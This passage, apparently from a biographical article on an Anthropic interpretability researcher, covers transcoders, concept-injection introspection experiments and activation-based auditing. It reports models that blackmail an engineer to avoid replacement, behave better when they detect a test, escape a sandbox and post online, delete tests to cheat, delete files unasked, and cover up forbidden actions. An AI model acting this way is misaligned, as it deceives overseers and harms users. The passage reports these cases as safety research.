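Cross-layer features may add to the problem. On an analogy prompt whose answer was the country with Copenhagen as its capital, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version reduced this to a few direct links. Critics outside Anthropic argue that training encourages such shortcuts, because the penalty on active features is lower for one step than for two. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged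 the risk and accepted it because it made the graphs easier to read, with an average path of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. They also said that researchers could use single-layer transcoders or even ordinary neurons instead. Another group has since reproduced one of the case studies using the neurons of an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. That makes the original finding more credible, but it weakens the case for first training a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute.

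These gaps limit the method's usefulness for safety. Lindsey and colleagues write that it might catch a model's hidden reasoning by luck, but would very likely miss the part that matters. Finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that the model was safe. They call the method a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term tool.

Outsiders could not at first check the work on Claude, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. The team responded mainly by helping others use the method on open models. Anthropic released a software library that two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, had built with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode then published replications and extensions together. The computing time is manageable for small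 models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for a model with two billion parameters takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis* (2026) reports an independent verification of the rhyming result in small transformers. It objects that the original evidence came from a proprietary model studied with proprietary tools. Only steering with cross-layer transcoder features exposed the planning circuit; six standard steering methods failed. This is good evidence that cross-layer transcoders can find things other methods miss, but it also means the confirmation depends on the same kind of tool as the original discovery.

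## Leading research on model psychology, and his role in December 2026

By April 2026, Lindsey was leading a group called "model psych" within Anthropic's interpretability team. In the interview with his father that month, he joked that "psych" might be short for psychology, psychiatry or psychic. If interpretability is like neuroscience, he said, his group works on the border between cognitive neuroscience and psychology. His profile at MATS, a programme that matches new AI safety researchers with mentors, lists the group's subjects as introspection, situational awareness, personas and representations of emotion. Situational awareness covers, for example, whether a model can tell a real task from a staged one.

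### Looking inside models before release

Before Anthropic releases a model, its staff test how the model behaves in many scenarios. Some include a temptation, such as a chance to sabotage an employer who plans to shut the model down. Lindsey's group examines the model's activations during these tests, and during training, for signs of deception or manipulation that don't appear in its text.

The group also looks for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. In the 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers found activation patterns representing this awareness, and the model misbehaved more often when they suppressed those patterns. Good behaviour in a test can therefore depend partly on the model recognising the test. Lindsey described such a result in the interview without naming the model.

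On the day of the interview, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it shared only with selected partners because the model was so good at finding security flaws. An early version had broken out of its test environment and posted material on the public internet. Lindsey said one of the harder parts of his job was now learning enough about computer security to understand what the model had done.

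### Concept injection

Audits would be easier if models could describe their own processing accurately, but often they can't. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a mistaken account of how it did addition. Conversation alone can't establish whether a model's descriptions are ever accurate, because the model could be imitating the many people who describe their thoughts in its training text.

Lindsey's solution was to put a known concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it noticed anything. He published the results online in October 2025 and in a paper the following January. The paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must depend causally on that state. The influence must run inside the model, not through text the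 model has already written. Finally, the model must internally represent the state *as* its own, beyond having an impulse to say a certain word.

The last condition is the hardest to test. If a researcher strengthens the pattern for "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because that word is now the most likely. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, because the pattern for "love" doesn't itself supply the answer "yes".

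To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

He then added this pattern to the activations h at one layer, with α setting the strength:

h → h + αv

The prompt explained that researchers might inject thoughts. The injection started just before the question and continued throughout the reply. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 randomly selected words and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The last rule excluded, for example, a reply in which Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental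 state, and then changed its answer.

### What the models detected

Of the nine production models Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when the injection was made at the most effective strength and layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Weaker injections often went undetected, and stronger ones could take over the reply. For example, an injection of "dust" led the model to report a faint speck of dust.

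The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, far below 20%. The other production models succeeded less often, and the more capable of them were not consistently better. Variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes gave many false alarms. None of the base models, which had been trained only to predict text, reported injections more often than they raised false alarms.

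To check whether an injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. It did not say yes more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought just to talk about the concept, so he changed the prompt to let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

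The results depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested introspection.

Another experiment tested whether the model would introspect without being told to. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 more often said the reply was intentional, and in the printed examples it invented a reason. Injecting the word after the forced reply had no such effect, so the model was apparently comparing the reply with its earlier activations. The injection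 worked best at a layer just over halfway through the model. The first experiment had not worked well at that layer, so Lindsey concluded that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

He concludes that current models have some "functional introspective awareness", but that it is highly unreliable. He notes that the experiments put models in an artificial situation, that he did not demonstrate the fourth condition directly, and that the models may have invented further details in their replies, including claims of emotion. He also advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness.

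### Objections and a proposed mechanism

Later work has mostly supported the claim that models detect injections, but has cast doubt on whether they know what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment in two large open models and report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that the models noticed something unusual but often guessed the wrong concept, most commonly "apple". Correct identification dropped sharply when the researchers stopped the injection before the reply. They conclude that a model names the right concept only because the injection is still steering its words. Lindsey had already written that he found it interesting that models noticed the injection, but unsurprising that they could name the concept. But his 20% figure counts only trials in which the model did both, so it doesn't measure either ability on its own.

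The worry about a bias towards "yes" has also persisted. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) cites work by Hahami and colleagues showing that simple yes-or-no tests partly reflect a general shift towards affirmative answers, although the introspection effect survives in a harder test with ten sentences. Lindsey's control reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because a modest push towards "yes" might change the answer to an uncertain question without changing the answer to an obvious one.

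The most detailed evidence comes from a follow-up paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Its lead researchers, Macar and Yang, say that Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen advised the work. Macar, Yang and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In one set of trials, the model detected 39% of the injections with no false alarms.

They tested the "yes" explanation with pairs of concepts, A and B. The patterns A − B and B − A are exact opposites, so if detection depended on a push in a single direction, at most one of them could trigger it. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both patterns triggered detection in 23.3% of cases. A general bias towards "yes" may contribute to detection, but it can't account for that result.

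The team then traced a two-stage process. By default, a set of "gate" features promotes the answer "no". Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carrier" features each respond weakly to different kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the main gates to the activations they would have had without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This process can detect a disturbance without identifying it, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results well.

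The ability appears to come from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In OLMo, whose developers release snapshots from each stage of training, reliable detection first appeared after this stage. Training on good replies alone did not produce it. Other training may hide the ability. When Macar, Yang and colleagues removed the activation pattern behind refusals from Gemma, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose, from zero to 7.3%.

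Singh and colleagues object that all this may be generic anomaly detection, and ask for evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection, provided the report meets Lindsey's conditions. Lindsey had suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism. The two sides agree on much of what happens inside the models, but disagree about whether such a simple process satisfies the fourth condition.

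The forum post *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* objects that no study measures how well an outsider would have done at the same task. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977 that people's explanations of their own behaviour are often no better than an observer's guesses. The objection applies to Lindsey because he favours a definition on which introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same effort. His rule that the model must report the injection before mentioning the concept helps answer the objection for that first report, because a reader would have had little evidence by then, but not for the rest of the reply.

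*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), a study led by Wes Gurnee, examined the broader question of which internal representations a model can report at all. It found that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The study introduced the Jacobian lens to read out the concepts in a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) later refined the lens by discarding noisy data.

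### Desperation, personas and guilt

Lindsey describes a language model as an author and Claude as a character it has learned to write. Sometimes the story makes the character act unlike itself. In one staged test, older models working as a company's email assistant learned that they were about to be replaced and that the man responsible was having an affair. Some of them blackmailed him. Lindsey compares this to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown early in a play must later go off, because the emails set up a story in which blackmail was the obvious next event.

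The same idea explains why a model would represent emotions. An angry person writes differently from a happy one, so a model that predicts human writing needs to represent anger and happiness. It then uses the same representations when it writes as Claude. His team studied these representations in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, which Anthropic includes among its main interpretability projects.

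In the April interview, Lindsey described one experiment from this work. The researchers gave Claude programming tasks that were very hard or impossible, along with tests that its code had to pass. As Claude kept failing, its activation pattern for desperation grew stronger with each attempt. Sometimes it then cheated, which models commonly do by deleting the test they can't pass. When the researchers suppressed the desperation pattern, Claude stopped cheating and admitted that it couldn't do the task. When they strengthened the pattern, it cheated more. Without these interventions, the researchers couldn't have ruled out that the rise in desperation was a by-product of failure that had no effect on the cheating.

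Lindsey gave the direction of these effects but not their size, and said they held "at least in some cases". Claude's distress was sometimes obvious from its text, which might be in capital letters. At other times it kept writing normal-looking code, so anyone reading only the text would have missed the warning.

Positive emotions, like negative ones, have been linked to bad behaviour. In early versions of Mythos Preview, activations for positive emotions rose before the model did destructive things the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting files. Steering against those emotions made the model more likely to stop and reconsider.

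Lindsey's father asked him whether Anthropic could deter bad behaviour by making Claude feel terrible about it. Lindsey said that his colleagues already monitor representations of guilt and shame during training, because they become active after the model does something it represents as bad. He opposed strengthening these representations. He argued that constant shame may stop a person from misbehaving but also has strange side effects, and that a model that imitates human psychology might develop similar ones. He would rather train Claude to handle failure as a wise and compassionate person would. He cited no experiment comparing the two approaches.

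### The December 2026 priorities

In the introspection paper, Lindsey had suggested that if models became good at reporting their own states, interpretability researchers might spend less time dissecting mechanisms and more time building "lie detectors" to check those reports. On 3 December 2026 he announced a broader change of direction for the interpretability team. For years its main goal had been to understand models completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also looking for new ways to describe model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

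One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming less reliable for catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors will have to inspect their activations.

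Another reason for this research is that models have already caused real incidents. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. His team has put considerable effort into investigating what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. He also wants interpretability to help predict how training will shape a model's future behaviour.

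Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues describe a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and that suit the team's strengths. Both teams now judge their work more by how useful it is for safety than by how completely it explains a model. Anthropic's update is based more on recent events, especially misconduct by deployed models and the decline of readable reasoning.

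The change also makes sense because attribution graphs had often failed to explain a model's answer. An auditor who needs to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested can learn something useful from one well-chosen activation pattern, without fully explaining the computation around it.

### His position and his view of AI's pace

Lindsey's MATS profile lists him as a Member of Technical Staff and the leader of the model psych team. When his father asked for his job title in April, Lindsey said he didn't really know his official title. He signed the December update on behalf of the whole interpretability team, but that doesn't establish that he leads it.

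In the same interview, he said that many people who work on AI in San Francisco expect radical social change within one to three years. He thought this was possible but didn't have a strong view. He added that new technology might spread more slowly than its abilities would suggest. Even so, he expected faster progress in AI than he had when he started in the field, and he found it hard to imagine that people would still work in the same way in ten years.
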